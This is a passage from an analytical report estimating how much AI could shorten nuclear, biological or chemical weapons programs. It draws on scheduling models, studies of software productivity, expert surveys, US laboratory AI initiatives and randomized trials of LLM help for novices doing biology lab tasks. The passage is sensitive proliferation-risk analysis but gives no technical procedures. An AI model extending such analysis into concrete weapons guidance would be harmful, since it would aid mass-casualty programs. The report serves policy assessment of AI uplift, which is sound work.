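|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10 years | 7 years |
| design, four times faster | 7.75 years | 7 years |
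| design, instant | 7 years | 7 years |
| material production, 2.5 times faster | 7 years | 5 years |
| design four times and material production 2.5 times faster | 4.75 years | 4 years |

When stages overlap, adding up the time AI saves on each stage separately can underestimate its total effect. Faster design alone saves nothing and faster material production alone saves two years, but together they save three. Overlap can therefore make AI matter less when it speeds up only one stage, or more than the separate savings suggest when it speeds up several.

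*Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) uses the same kind of scheduling model to study how to slow a program down. It models a state that wants its first small batch of weapons as soon as possible and an opponent with limited resources that wants to delay that batch as long as possible.

Outsiders rarely know the schedule of a secret program. Two analysts could agree that AI makes design four times faster and still disagree about whether it shortens the program by 22.5 percent or not at all, because one thinks the stages follow each other and the other thinks they overlap.

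### Years saved, share of time saved and the chance of finishing

Years saved is the easiest measure to understand, and probably the most useful to a diplomat, who has to fit negotiations into the time that remains. But it is misleading when analysts compare programs of very different lengths. By Hymans's dates, the American program took three years and the North Korean one took 29, so saving two years would have cut the American program by two thirds and the North Korean one by about 7 percent.

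The share of time saved corrects for program length, so it is better for comparing AI's effect across programs. But it can hide how much time AI saves, since 20 percent of a ten-year program is two years and 20 percent of a three-year program is about seven months. The share also depends on when the state starts using AI. In the example with stages in sequence, a state that gets AI only after finishing its design still has seven years of work ahead, and faster design would not shorten that work.

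Neither measure applies when AI lets a program succeed that would otherwise have failed, because a failed program has no finish date to compare with.

The change in the probability of finishing by a given date can express AI's effect even when some programs never finish, because those programs count as unfinished on that date. In a hypothetical group of ten states that each run a weapons program, four get a weapon after exactly ten years without AI and six never do. With AI, those four finish after eight years, three of the others finish after twenty, and three still fail.

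AI has helped seven of these states and harmed none. Yet the average duration of the successful programs has risen from 10 years to about 13, because it now includes three slow programs that would otherwise have failed. The share of states with a weapon within twenty years, which has risen from 40 percent to 70 percent, is a much better measure of AI's effect. An analyst who compared only the averages would wrongly conclude that AI had slowed weapons programs down.

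This measure is misleading if the analyst picks a poor date. In the same example, 40 percent of the states have a weapon after ten years with or without AI, so a ten-year deadline shows no effect. With a nine-year deadline, AI raises the share from zero to 40 percent. Giving the probabilities for several dates largely solves this problem.

A harder problem is estimating the probabilities. For ordinary government projects, GAO recommends a schedule risk analysis, which uses statistical simulation to estimate how confident managers can be of meeting a completion date. The simulation starts from a good critical-path schedule, and outsiders studying a secret weapons program would have to guess both the schedule and the risks. But calculating years saved or the share of time saved requires the same guesses about the schedule and leaves out the risk of failure.

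### What happened in software

Software development is the best available test of how speeding up single tasks affects a whole project. Developers adopted AI early and in large numbers, and the websites where they work together record every step from writing code to publishing a program.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the best-known of these sites. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. They looked at three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, supervised agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work alone on a task the developer assigns.

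The researchers measured output at several stages before a finished product. A commit is a set of related changes that a developer records together. A pull request asks colleagues to review changes and merge them into the main code, and a release is a version packaged for users. The table gives the increase in each kind of output about five to seven months after developers adopted the tool.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
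|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | no estimate |

The paper's main result is that all three generations of tools together raised coding activity, measured in commits, by 180 percent, but raised releases by only 30 percent. Autonomous agents cannot publish a release themselves, so the 30 percent comes from autocomplete and supervised agents alone. Those two raised commits by about 140 percent, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 30 percent rise in releases, though the gap is still large.

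These figures measure output in a fixed period, so they need converting to time for the formula. If developers work the same hours and publish 30 percent more releases, each release takes 1/1.3 as long, a saving of about 23 percent. A 140 percent rise in commits means that s is 2.4. The formula then gives a 23 percent saving if p is about 0.4, which would mean developers had spent 40 percent of their time on the work that AI made faster. That seems plausible, but it is a weak test, because some value of p would fit any result in which releases rose less than commits. A better test would measure how developers spent their time before they had AI.

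Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each layer of production combines the output of the layer below with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, so one is a poor substitute for the other. Extra code adds little unless people also put more effort into the next step. As in Amdahl's argument, even unlimited automation of one layer gives a limited gain. If human effort stays constant, the values they fitted to autocomplete imply that unlimited code would raise output at the next layer by about 59 percent and releases by about 9 percent. They describe the model as highly stylized, so these ceilings are rough.

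Developers might adopt AI tools just before busy periods, which would make the tools look more effective than they are. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. One, a paid GitHub subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Commits rose by 23 percent after developers adopted the other, a tool for packaging software. Even if busy periods caused that entire increase, they would explain only a small part of the 109 percent increase for supervised agents.

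The gains shrank again once the software reached users. The number of new apps on Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any store where the researchers could measure it. They could not tell whether the extra apps were worse or whether users had not found them.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed one software company over 28 months. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. A stricter estimate, which removes the effect of company-wide changes, puts the effect of AI at about 1.5 times.

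Review then became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. After adjusting for size, pull requests the company labeled as AI-authored took about 22 percent longer from first commit to final decision than others by the same developer in the same month. Harder tasks may have been more likely to get the label, so AI may not have caused all of the delay.

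The company was therefore producing about twice as much work per developer, but each piece of AI-authored work took longer from start to finish. This matters for weapons programs because a state that wants its first weapon is waiting for one project to finish, whereas a software company benefits from finishing more projects each month. Studies that count output can show a large gain from AI even when no single project finishes sooner.

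*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found signs of the same strain in a much larger sample, public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, a rate that held steady from early 2024. For pull requests with signs of AI, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed that gap, which suggests that a few very active people account for most of it. Among those the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many AI agents at once, the rate fell from about 50 percent to below 30 percent.

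Neither He and colleagues nor Demirer and colleagues could assign AI tools at random, and software may be a poor guide to other fields. Demirer and colleagues caution that software development is by far the most advanced use of generative AI to date. A weapons program also has stages, such as building a plant, that have no real equivalent in software. The finding most likely to carry over is that speeding up one stage increases the demands on the next.

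### Reorganized work and fewer failed attempts

The formula assumes that the program keeps the same stages in the same order, and that only their speed changes. AI might also change the stages or their order. In the ten-year example, suppose AI made it possible to plan material production before the design was complete, so that the two could run side by side. The program would take seven years instead of ten even though no stage had become faster. The formula would predict no saving, because s would still be 1.

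AI could also reduce the number of failed attempts. Suppose each attempt at a stage takes a year and has a one-in-four chance of success. The stage then takes four years on average. If better analysis raises the chance to one in two, the average falls to two years, although each attempt still takes a year. A researcher who measured how much AI sped up a single attempt would find no effect.

Fewer failures also make the program more likely to succeed at all. If the government gives up after four failed attempts, the stage succeeds 68 percent of the time at the lower chance of success per attempt and 94 percent at the higher one. The probability of finishing within four years would reflect this effect, most of which would be left out of an estimate of years saved.

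Some of the software evidence supports this reply. Demirer and colleagues fitted a model to data on autocomplete, and supervised agents raised the number of files, commits and pull requests by far more than it predicted. They attribute the difference to agents helping with later layers as well as with writing code. They expect that the gap between coding activity and releases may narrow as tools take over more layers.

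The company that He and colleagues studied also reorganized, mostly by letting more work bypass human review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes afterwards, so there was no sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues note that this measure misses hidden defects.

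A weapons program would probably find it harder than a software company to cut back on checking. The software company can usually undo a bad change quickly and cheaply, but engineers at a physical plant may not discover an error until a part has been built and fails. Correcting it could then take longer than the check would have. Unreliable advice from an AI could therefore increase the number of failed attempts instead of reducing it.

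The formula also assumes that the state's goal stays fixed. If design becomes faster, its scientists may use the saved time to try for a more advanced design, and the program could take as long as before.

Reorganizing takes time and competent managers. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, reports that Demirer blames workflows designed before AI existed and recommends smaller teams and moving people to the late stages where work piles up. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised a developer's output by only about 12 percent at first, and output doubled only after about nine months of use. They compare this with the computers that firms bought between the 1970s and the 1990s, which paid off only after a delay and alongside new skills and ways of working.

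The two studies differ on why the gains grew. Demirer and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to better AI models, because the effect among early users of one agent, Claude Code, rose sharply when a stronger model came out. The study by He and colleagues found that output rose with a developer's accumulated use, but it could not separate this from the release of better models. If better models are the main cause, a state could gain much of the benefit by getting access to them. If practice and reorganization matter more, the benefit depends on how well the state runs its program, and the badly managed programs that Hymans describes would gain the least.

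## Whether AI could shorten a nuclear program

The argument that AI could shorten a nuclear weapons program has four premises:

1. Much of a program's duration goes to design, engineering and fault-finding.
2. AI can do a large part of that work.
3. The work lies on the critical path.
4. States would trust AI and manage to absorb it.

Each premise can be partly true, and the time AI could save depends on the product of those fractions. Suppose technical work takes 60 percent of a ten-year program, AI can help with half of that work, and two thirds of that half lies on the critical path. AI then affects 20 percent of the program's duration, or two years. If it makes that part twice as fast, the state saves one year.

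More generous guesses give a much larger saving. If technical work takes 80 percent of the program, AI can help with three quarters of that work, all of the work it helps with is on the critical path, and AI makes that work four times faster, the state saves 4.5 years. These numbers are invented, but they show how people who disagree only moderately about each premise can reach very different conclusions.

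### How much of the time is technical work

Hymans's table gives the length of each program but not how the scientists spent that time. Estimates exist for a few parts of the work. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design, a third of the 18 years Hymans gives for the whole program. Iran knew that its first centrifuge was a poor design, but it could not test one based on a new design until 2009. By Hymans's dates, that was 24 years after its program began.

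Engineering can therefore take up a large part of a program. But if Hymans is right about management, the slowest programs also lost years to interference and distrust, so technical work probably took up a smaller share of their time than it did in well-run programs.

Bad management can also look like a technical problem, because a fault that a good team finds in a month might take a frightened or divided team two years. An AI adviser could help if the team did not know what was wrong, but it would be much less useful if the engineers knew and were afraid to tell their superiors.

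### How much of that work AI could do

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, David Allison and Stephen Herzog argue that AI could have a large effect on nuclear programs. They think large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, may soon replace some of the skilled people that weapons programs have traditionally needed. In their worst case, the leading models match entire weapon design teams within a few years. Nobody would have to build such a model specifically for weapons. Companies want models that are good at mathematics, coding and science in general because they can sell such models to more customers, and Allison and Herzog argue that these abilities carry over to weapons work.

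If AI can help less experienced people do specialists' work, it could save more time than its effect on any single task suggests, because a shortage of specialists forces a country to do some tasks one after another. Suppose two tasks take two years each, and a country has only one team that can do either. The team needs four years to do both. If AI lets a less experienced team do one of them at the same time, the work takes two years, although neither task has become faster. Yugoslavia, which lost key scientists to emigration, might have gained from this.

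Allison and Herzog accept that AI models in 2025 often had narrow expertise and could be less reliable than human researchers. They project their worst case from the speed of recent progress and give no example of AI replacing a weapons specialist.

Bajema and Zarka surveyed a larger group of experts. Their year-long study, sponsored by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, began with a literature review and interviews. They then sent out a survey of about 150 questions and held a workshop where people from government, universities and industry discussed the results. Respondents answered some questions on a rating scale and others in writing. They completed only the sections that matched their expertise, and each nuclear question drew between 20 and 42 answers. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries.

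Most of the nuclear respondents agreed that predictive AI, which finds patterns in existing data, could help with weapon design if it had good data. They thought generative AI, which produces new text, images or 3D models, would help less. They expected some help with running the plants that make fissile material, limited by scarce data and the complexity of the work. They also expected small gains in manufacturing from robots and 3D printing, but doubted that these would do much for the most specialized parts.

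Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI speeds up work but helps most where a state already has expertise and resources, and does not bring weaker states up to the same level. Across nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, their respondents expected the largest near-term effects in operational planning and disinformation, neither of which helps a state build its first weapon sooner.

The survey cannot show how much time AI would save, because it asked about help at each stage, not months saved. An expert who expected AI to save a week could have given the same answer as one who expected it to save a year. Either could also have been thinking of a stage that is not on the critical path. The samples were also small. With 20 respondents, two people changing their minds would turn a 12 to 8 majority into a tie. Bajema and Zarka report the nuclear results in phrases such as "most respondents", without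 percentages.

The survey also predates the AI models of 2026, because Bajema and Zarka finished their report in September 2025. They warn that nuclear experts, whose field moves slowly, can become dangerously complacent about AI. The survey may therefore understate how much AI can now help with desk work. It is probably more reliable on barriers that depend less on model quality, such as access to material and facilities.

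In an analysis of trends that draws on discussions with experts, Bajema and Zarka write that AI might speed up nuclear development when combined with other technologies such as 3D printing and robotics. The combination might help with hands-on work as well as knowledge. They don't estimate how much time it would save.

*Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a second study based on expert interviews, also does not estimate how long a program would take. Shaw, Williams and colleagues interviewed 32 specialists for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, and list a higher risk of nuclear proliferation and terrorism among their three main risks. But they chose not to study how AI might help less capable actors acquire nuclear weapons.

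Allison and Herzog disagree with the survey respondents largely about data. Bajema and Zarka argue that an AI model is limited by its training data, and that while the basic science of nuclear weapons is public, the design details are secret. Allison and Herzog think that general scientific ability can make up for much of the missing data. Bajema and Zarka partly allow for this, since they expect AI's role to grow dramatically if models ever master the basic laws of physics, chemistry and biology. The two pairs may therefore disagree more about when models will reach that level than about whether they could.

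*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written by scientists at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, gives examples of how quickly AI can overturn expectations. In one, the accuracy of predicted structures for the most complex proteins rose from about 14 percent in 1994 to 32 percent in 2016. At that pace, it would have taken until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold has already achieved. Another example is an AI weather model that runs 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations.

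These examples are a good reason not to dismiss large speed-ups. But both systems make predictions, and both learned from decades of openly available measurements. A new weapons program would not have comparable measurements. Faster simulations also cannot save more time than simulations take up on the critical path.

Generous and colleagues also explain that AI changes the economics of research most when answers are easy to check, because a system can then try thousands of solutions and keep the one that works, even if nearly all of them are wrong. A weapons program has some problems like this, but engineers can check many others only by building something and running it. For those, a thousand suggestions from an AI system could mean more work.

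### Fissile material in a first program

A state starting its first program has to produce or otherwise obtain fissile material, and both sides see this step as the main limit on how much AI could help. Bajema and Zarka point out that AI cannot produce weapons-usable uranium or plutonium. Allison and Herzog expect design work to shrink quickly but write that "material throughput and physics impose hard stops". A plant can process only so much material in a given time, however good the advice its operators get.

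AI might, however, shorten the production of fissile material by helping engineers design the plant and make it work. In the hypothetical seven-year program from the previous section, weapon design runs alongside five years of material production, and assembly takes two more. If engineering and fault-finding at the plant take two of those five years, and building and running it take three, then halving the engineering time with AI would cut material production to four years and the whole program to six, a reduction of about 14 percent.

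Civilian nuclear power offers a rough comparison. Reactor designs have existed for decades, yet long development times have troubled the industry throughout its history. The US Department of Energy (DOE) now wants to use AI to design, license, manufacture, build and operate reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). That list suggests that design is only one of the stages where reactor projects lose time. A secret weapons plant would not need a license, but it would still need construction, equipment and trained operators, and hiding them would cause further delays.

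So the premise that AI speeds up work on the critical path is only partly true for a first program. It seems most likely to hold where a state has the equipment but cannot get it to work.

### Whether states could absorb AI

Montgomery doubts that new technologies change the pace of proliferation much. He divides the spread of a technology into four stages: diffusion, when new users get access to it; adoption, when they put it into widespread use; integration, when they change their existing systems to use it; and stabilization, when other governments act to contain or reverse its effects. The technology can fail to have an effect at any stage, and a weapons program is a complex system that is hard to reorganize around something new.

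Kemp's main case is the A. Q. Khan network, the likeliest place for technology transfer to have sped up proliferation because Khan was selling exactly what a program needs. But Khan's stolen centrifuge plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they came without the tacit knowledge of the people who drew them up. Pakistan had to change all its enrichment plans when it switched to them from its own simpler project. Kemp estimates that countries developing a basic centrifuge on their own needed two years on average, while Pakistan needed six. Libya and Iran inherited the same difficulties, and Khan himself said that they lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how.

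Montgomery also notes that the states that look for outside help are often those least able to use it. If this applies to AI, the states with the most to gain from an AI adviser would be the worst at using its advice. Foreign help can even set a program back by committing it to a technology that the state's industry cannot support.

Montgomery's evidence is weaker on two points. The countries that developed centrifuges in two years may simply have had better engineers than Pakistan, in which case the comparison overstates how much Khan's plans hurt its program. North Korea was also probably making centrifuge parts at home by 2009, which suggests that a state can absorb foreign technology. Montgomery replies that North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's network did not bring that test forward.

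AI also differs from a set of blueprints because it can answer follow-up questions and adjust its advice to the equipment a state has. Khan's customers received fixed plans made for someone else's factories. Montgomery says little about this difference. He discusses AI mainly as a way to detect weapons programs, and the AI studies he cites there date from 2020 and 2021, before chatbots became widely available.

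Allison and Herzog reply that Montgomery reasons from technologies based on hardware, while AI is a general commercial product that spreads quickly, so most states will already have people who know how to use it. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobbyists who raced drones became the core of the military's drone operations.

This answer is good on diffusion and adoption but weaker on integration. Ukraine's drone racers already had the skill the army needed, but using AI to write reports does not teach an engineer to run an enrichment plant. The software company in the previous section had skilled staff and strong support from its managers, and it still needed about nine months of AI use before output doubled. Reorganizing work would probably be harder in a secret program that keeps its teams apart.

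Public AI models sometimes produce false answers that sound plausible, and Bajema and Zarka argue that only users with considerable expertise can recognize them. Perón, who trusted Richter's fusion claims, would have been no better at judging an AI model's answers. Many of Bajema and Zarka's interviewees thought that anyone who needs AI for basic technical questions probably could not put the answers into practice.

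Bajema and Zarka suspect that some governments would not use AI in the near term, because weapons programs tend to prefer proven methods. Their argument may have been more convincing when using AI meant building a special system. Engineers now use general models for everyday work, so AI could enter a program without any decision by its leaders. Building a customized model still takes computing power, good data and people who understand both AI and nuclear engineering, and Bajema and Zarka note that institutions rarely have these skills in the same team.

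Montgomery's conclusion that the net effect will be small covers the reactions of other governments, such as export controls and sabotage, as well as program duration. If AI saved a state two years of engineering and those reactions then delayed it by two years, his conclusion would still be correct, even though AI had shortened the technical work considerably.

### Established arsenals and the Genesis Mission

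Public evidence of AI in actual nuclear weapons work comes mainly from the United States, which built its first weapon in 1945. For an established arsenal, the relevant time is how long it takes to design or modify a warhead. A nominee for a senior post at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for US warheads, told a Senate committee that the agency used AI to maintain and modernize all current warheads (The Washington Times, 2025).

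In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which connects DOE's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data with AI. DOE says the goal is to double the productivity and impact of US research and development within a decade. NNSA describes "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines" as part of its mission under the program. DOE promises in a fact sheet to cut the "time to solution" from years to months, and the head of NNSA, Brandon Williams, has spoken of cutting the time for discovery "from months to minutes".

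None of these goals comes with a clear definition of what officials will measure. The think tank IFP has criticized the Genesis Mission for this, noting that the executive order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, which had one goal, while DOE's first list for Genesis had 26.

Even meeting the doubling target would not halve the length of a program. Doubling productivity in ten years means raising it by about 7 percent a year, so a program that started today would not get the full benefit until the tenth year. If productivity grew steadily toward the target, and all of the gains went into finishing sooner, a program of pure research and development that would take ten years at today's productivity would take about 7.6. A real program also has to build things, so it would save less time.

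The most concrete result so far is Aires Tide, a test vehicle that NNSA laboratories designed and built using AI, supercomputers and 3D printing. NNSA (2026) says they developed it seven times faster and 15 times more cheaply than with traditional manufacturing. In May 2026 the laboratories dropped it from 32,000 feet in two successful flight tests at an army site in Utah.

Aires Tide is a proof of concept, not a warhead. NNSA does not say how many months the project took or which earlier project it used for comparison, and it credits the gain to AI, supercomputers and 3D printing together, so outsiders cannot tell how much came from AI. The agency also has an interest in showing that the Genesis Mission works.

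For comparison, Generous and colleagues write that even modest changes to existing US warheads typically take a decade. If the sevenfold speed-up applied to a third of that time, all of it on the critical path, the project would take a little over seven years. To finish in a year and a half, the laboratories would have to speed up everything sevenfold, including production and testing.

DOE's choice of projects suggests that it sees delays well beyond the design stage. Its first list, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, includes one project to integrate design with production and another to streamline production and remove red tape. According to Scientific American, DOE also plans to use AI for safety planning at high-hazard weapons facilities. A later list, *Genesis Mission*, adds a project on faster design of weapon components and systems.

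The speed-ups at US laboratories probably overstate what a state without nuclear weapons could achieve with the same AI. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, says the laboratory is important to Genesis because it combines secret data, experimental facilities and computing power. A new program would have little of this. US laboratories also start with tested designs, a stock of fissile material and staff who can recognize a wrong answer.

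Some differences point the other way. Bajema and Zarka expect AI to be of limited use to advanced nuclear states, which have already optimized their designs, and think it could have greater effects for states new to the work. A state that wants one crude weapon may also accept much lower standards of safety and reliability than the US laboratories do, so it may not need some of the steps that make up the decade-long American process. The US figures are good evidence that AI, together with other tools, can speed up parts of weapons work, but they don't show how much time a first program would save.

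### Latent states

Bajema and Zarka write that AI helps most where expertise and resources already exist, but also that it may do more for newcomers than for established nuclear states. Both can be true if the greatest gains go to a state with strong science and industry that has never built a weapon, which describes many latent states.

The four premises also fit a latent state better than a first program that starts from nothing. A latent state already has the plants to produce fissile material, so that step may take weeks instead of years, and weaponization then determines how long the program takes. Iran was in this position in 2022, when US officials expected weaponization to take about a year, so halving that time would have saved about six months.

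That would save a far larger share of the time than the 14 percent in the example of a first program, but fewer months, and the saving could never exceed the year. It is unclear how much of the year AI could affect, because public estimates do not separate calculation from making and testing parts. Bajema and Zarka's respondents were skeptical about the most specialized parts, and limited access to secret design data would also hold back a latent state.

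In most latent states, including Japan, the longest delay is the wait for a political decision to build a weapon, which may never be made. Montgomery lists Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany among the countries whose efforts never got past exploration, which he attributes to a lack of clear motivation.

AI might still influence whether a state starts a nuclear program. Allison and Herzog argue that governments once deterred by the complexity of a program may come to see a bomb as feasible. This would add programs without shortening any, because these states would otherwise have had none.

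## Whether AI could shorten a biological or chemical program

In a first nuclear program, the need to produce fissile material limits how much time AI can save. Biological and chemical programs have no such step, and a state with large medical and chemical industries may already have most of the equipment. Research then takes up a larger share of the program, so AI could save a larger share of the time if it speeds up research.

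The lack of a material stockpile also makes AI's effect harder to estimate. Two analysts may disagree about how much time AI would save simply because they place the state at different stages of its program.

### Waiting for knowledge and waiting for experiments

Scientists in a biological program spend part of their time reading, planning and interpreting results, and part waiting for experiments to finish. AI can speed up the reading and planning, but it cannot make organisms grow faster. Later stages depend even more on physical work. A process that works in a small laboratory may fail at a larger scale, and scientists usually find out only by trying it.

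Suppose a program takes five years, about as long as Iraq's biological program took after its restart in 1985. Two years go to research, one to testing, and two to scaling up and weaponization, all in sequence. Half of the research time is desk work and half is experiments. If AI makes the desk work four times faster, the program is nine months, or 15 percent, shorter. If AI also helps scientists choose better experiments, so that they need only half as many, the saving grows to 15 months, or 25 percent. If fewer failures then cut the time for testing, scaling up and weaponization by a third, the saving reaches 27 months, or 45 percent.

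These numbers are invented, but most of the largest saving comes from running fewer experiments, not from thinking faster between them. The time saved therefore depends heavily on how well AI can choose experiments.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested how well AI agents choose the next step in research, using 20 decisions from the records of real drug and genomics laboratories. Each agent saw the evidence the laboratory had at the time, committed to a next step, and was graded against what the laboratory had actually decided. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. The agents were good at interpreting past experiments but rarely chose the right next one. They often had the necessary knowledge, because a one-sentence hint was enough for them to use it.

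Astra took a median of five minutes per task and Opus took 35. That 30-minute difference hardly matters when an experiment runs for weeks, but a bad choice wastes the whole experiment. One limit of the test is that each agent tried each task only once. Another is that a laboratory's decision isn't always the best one, so an agent could lose marks for a sensible alternative.

Scientists describe a similar imbalance. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports on a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. About 44 percent said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41 percent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Of those who saved time with AI, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of the time saved on checking its output.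 The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted unusually heavy users of AI.

Companies have so far seen little benefit from AI in laboratory work. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* cites a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders by the Pistoia Alliance, a life-sciences industry group. In that survey, 54 percent saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, while 1 percent saw it doing so in laboratory work with physical samples. A secret weapons program would gain little from the most widely reported benefit because it would not make regulatory submissions.

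Robotic laboratories could speed up the experiments themselves. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a civilian project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran them in an automated laboratory. The project made a test protein 40 percent more cheaply than the previous record. Even with this automation, the six rounds of experiments took six months.

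People chose the project's goal, set its limits and improved some of the materials, so AI does not deserve all the credit. The result is also a comparison of costs, so it does not show whether a human team would have been faster or slower. James Zou, a Stanford researcher whom Hall interviewed, said that laboratories can automate only a fairly limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal work is much harder to automate.

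### The randomized trial with novices

The largest direct test of AI's help with laboratory work used volunteers with almost no laboratory experience. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned the 153 volunteers to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. The volunteers worked without guidance for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five laboratory tasks that together model making a virus.

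Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all the volunteers.

So few people finished the harder tasks that Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 means AI lowered the success rate. The model gives about an 85 percent probability that AI helps at all.

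The results on time matter more for the length of a program. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier and with fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in time for the other tasks or for the core sequence. Because the volunteers worked on several tasks at once, they treated these times as a sign of overall efficiency, not as the speed of a single task. Only nine people completed the core sequence, so the trial had little chance of detecting a time saving there.

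The trial also had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because far fewer volunteers finished the core sequence than expected. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12 percent would finish without AI and 27 percent with it. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. With a few more weeks, the AI group might have finished more tasks than the other group, or the same difficult steps might have stopped both.

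AI models have done much better in written tests. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In a 2026 study of tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. Tacit knowledge may explain some of the gap. Both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone than by reading instructions.

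Bad advice from the AI models explains some of it too. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the tasks. In the original analysis, 56 people had seemed ready for the hands-on part, and 12 of them (21 percent) succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41 percent. The models had often given wrong advice during planning, which people do entirely on a computer.

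Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might show a larger effect. However, they examined only part of the work closely. The people who planned correctly may also have been better at lab work, so the 41 percent is an upper estimate of how well the others would have done with good advice.

### Why a state team is different

A state would give the work to trained biologists. A team that already succeeds nine times out of ten cannot raise its success rate 1.4-fold. Such a team can gain mainly by finishing sooner, which the trial was least able to measure.

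Trained scientists might benefit from AI either more or less than novices. They can recognize wrong answers and ask better questions, which Hong and colleagues suggest may be why AI has helped trained researchers in other studies. But they already know much of what an AI model would tell a beginner. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that experts are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than new basic skills. Working faster would shorten a program, but the review does not estimate how much faster experts would work.

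The trial also left out much of what a state program has to do. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and tested each task separately, so no one had to combine the tasks into one project. The volunteers worked alone for about 156 hours each, whereas a state program employs teams for years. Those teams may have to work in secret, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found can stop them from learning from one another.

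Nobody appears to have published a randomized laboratory trial with 2026 models or with experienced scientists. An organizer of the 2025 trial wrote *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (randomized controlled trial) for GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy. The paper recommends repeating such trials every six months and starting to pilot designs that could measure AI's effect on experts. The organizer thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of skilled staff, not of money. It is unclear whether trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect outside the laboratory.

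According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one recent study found that AI helped substantially with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon, while earlier studies found little or no effect. Like the 2025 trial, these studies compare people with and without AI on separate tasks, so they cannot show how much AI would shorten a whole program.

### Drug and vaccine development

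Drug development provides the closest public evidence of how AI changes the length of a long biological project. Companies have used AI for years to look for new drugs, and the later stages of development have public start and end dates. A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years from discovery to approval, according to *From Lab to Clinic*, a review of AI in the drug industry.

One much-cited example is a drug for a lung disease from Insilico Medicine. With AI, the company took about 18 months to choose a biological target and develop a refined candidate drug, which typically takes four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. The drug entered its first human trial in 2021, and an early trial of whether it works ended in 2023. *The expanding role of artificial intelligence in personalised medicine* gives the usual discovery time as six years. The table shows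 the share of total development time AI would save under different baselines, if everything after discovery takes as long as usual.

| Usual discovery time | Usual total time | Time saved | Share of time saved |
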